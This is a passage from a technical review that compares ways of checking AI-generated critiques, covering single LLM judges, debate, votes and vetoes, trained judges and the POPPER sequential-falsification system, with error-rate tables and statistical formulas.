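But this experiment doesn't show that debate makes verdicts worse. In the posted code, both methods score the conversations with the single judge's prompt, which doesn't mention the defenders' arguments. The code also contains a scoring prompt that does mention them, but the multi-round method never uses it. If Burleigh ran this code, the debate could not have affected the scores, and the difference must have another cause, such as averaging scores over several rounds. Burleigh's version also had no jury, compared one reading with up to four rounds, and came with no significance test.

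The objection to the single judge's prompt still applies. The 2026 version doesn't address it or cite Burleigh, and its appendix prints the same prompt. The new comparisons with ChatEval and PandaLM strengthen the evaluation, but the lead of almost 14 points over a single judge may still partly reflect a poor prompt.

### Votes, vetoes and trained scores

Evidence on voting is mixed. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) cites a study in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one leading model at as little as a seventh of the cost. In a small test of a model that combines several judgements, *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found no clear case in which a larger pool made the model more consistent than a single judge.

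Jain and colleagues tested votes and vetoes on actual critiques, the feedback on students' programs described earlier. Their figures allow a comparison of the four-judge veto with a stricter one and with the single judge that was best at catching invalid feedback:

| Rule | Valid feedback kept ($a$) | Invalid feedback kept ($b$) | $a/b$ | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.8 | 1 |
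| Any four judges can veto | 95.5% | 69.1% | 1.4 | 14 |
| Any one judge can veto | at least 58% | about 26% | at least 2.2 | 14 |

The last row follows from the share of valid feedback that all 14 judges accepted (58%) and the share of invalid feedback that none of them caught (26%, or about 29% according to a caption in the paper). The true value of $a$ may be higher than 58%, because a missing label would not count as a veto.

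Gemini alone removed more invalid feedback than the four-judge veto, with a fourteenth as many calls, but it also rejected about four times as much valid feedback. Neither would be enough if most critiques were invalid. If 5% of the critiques were valid, Gemini would raise that share to about 9% and the four-judge veto to about 7%. Letting any one judge veto a critique would raise it to at least 10%, but could reject up to 42% of the valid critiques.

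Jain and colleagues obtained their best result with a different method, which estimates how much of a model's feedback is valid without deciding which items are. If $s$ is the share of critiques that a judge accepts, and someone has measured $a$ and $b$ on labelled examples, the share of valid critiques is

$$p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

In the earlier example, 38% of the critiques survived a filter with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, which gives $p = 0.3$. Jain and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this relationship to all 14 judges. With labelled feedback from five models, their largest error in estimating another model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best veto. The fitted model produced this twofold gain, although Agarwal credits the veto. The fitted model can monitor a filter but can't replace one, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the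 same whichever model writes the feedback.

A developer can also train a judge on labelled critiques. Pan and colleagues' small model, for example, rejected far more invalid code comments after training, without any exchange. PandaLM scored three points higher than the single judge and used only 250 more tokens per comparison. But Jain and colleagues warn that trained judges can overfit when examples are scarce and often need retraining for a new task. Labelling also takes a lot of work, and they spent about 200 person-hours annotating the feedback of five additional models.

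### POPPER

A filter can replace arguments with statistical tests. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system that checks hypotheses such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" against existing data. It looks for evidence against the null hypothesis, which is that the gene has no such effect:

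1. A design agent works out what the data should look like if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the gene's activity should not correlate with that of genes related to interleukin-2. The agent sees descriptions of the data tables but not the data.
2. Another model checks that this prediction really follows from the null hypothesis, and discards the test if it doesn't.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the prediction is true.
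4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies it by the earlier e-values.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user allows, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

The conversion in step 4 is

$$e = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the average e-value is at most 1, and so is the average of their product. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 reaches 10 at most one time in ten, so a threshold of 10 limits the error rate to 10%. This limit holds even though POPPER stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Someone who ran five independent tests and accepted the hypothesis if any p-value fell below 0.1 would be wrong up to 41% of the time.

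In the published example, the first test of ZAP70 found nothing ($p = 1$), which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second gave $p = 0.0088$ and raised the product to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave $p = 0.00047$. The final product was 30.78, above 10. These numbers fit $\kappa = 1/2$ if POPPER treated the missing result as $p = 1$.

If the hypothesis is a critique, $\alpha$ is an upper limit on $b$, the chance that an invalid critique survives. In the X-ray example, comparing the program's accuracy on familiar and new patients could test the critique that it recognises patients. POPPER has no challenger to offer another explanation of the result, although the check in step 2 partly serves that purpose.

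With $\alpha = 0.1$ and Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER accepted 8 to 10% of false hypotheses and 58 to 64% of true ones across three test sets. These rates are much better than those of the vetoes, but POPPER had data to test the hypotheses with. At these rates, if only 5% of the candidates were true, only about a quarter of the accepted ones would be true. POPPER's guarantee limits the chance of accepting any given false hypothesis. Huang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of limiting the share of accepted hypotheses that are false.

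The guarantee also depends on how well the models carry out their steps. Without the check in step 2, POPPER accepted 30 to 34% of the false hypotheses about genes. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, it accepted 78% of the false gene hypotheses in one set, although the mathematics was the same. Huang and colleagues found that misread p-values were the most common cause of failure, followed by badly designed tests.

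Their false hypotheses were also easier to reject than many false hypotheses in real research, because they created them by shuffling columns of data, which removes every association. In real data, a false hypothesis may come with a strong correlation that has another cause. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* makes the related point that a significant result on a single dataset is not verification.

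In a comparison with nine biologists and statisticians, POPPER had similar error rates and worked 9.7 times faster, but the study was too small to rule out important differences.

### Comparing the methods

If someone can test a critique directly, that test should usually come first. In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, one test refuted a claimed flaw that ten reviewers had endorsed. For critiques that nobody can test, D3 does not show that arguments add anything to a vote. Elasky and colleagues provide better evidence for an exchange, because a critic helped some weak judges while a second consultant did not. But the judges did no better after a full debate than after the critic's first statement. A sensible starting point is therefore one well-prompted verifier, with a second opinion from a stronger model if one is available. A longer exchange is worth using only if it does better than these on labelled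 critiques.

| Method | What it needs | Error it mainly reduces | Cost per critique | Works where no test exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | A capable model and a good prompt | False survivors, if the model can recognise invalid critiques | One model call | Yes |
| Repeated votes | Judges that make different errors | Random errors of both kinds, but not shared ones | One call per vote | Yes |
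| Veto | Several judges, and labelled examples to set the threshold | False survivors, with more false rejections | One call per judge | Yes |
| Trained score | Many labelled critiques of the same kind | Depends on the training examples | About one call, after labelling and training | Yes, for similar critiques |
| Direct test | Work that someone can run, and a correct expected result | Both kinds | Writing and running the test | No |
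| POPPER | Relevant data and a model that can analyse it | False survivors, down to a chosen rate if its assumptions hold | Up to three to five analyses in the published tests | No |
| Exchange | Capable models on both sides and a judge that checks their claims | Mostly false survivors, with some false rejections | About four to six times a single judge in D3 | Yes, but less reliably |
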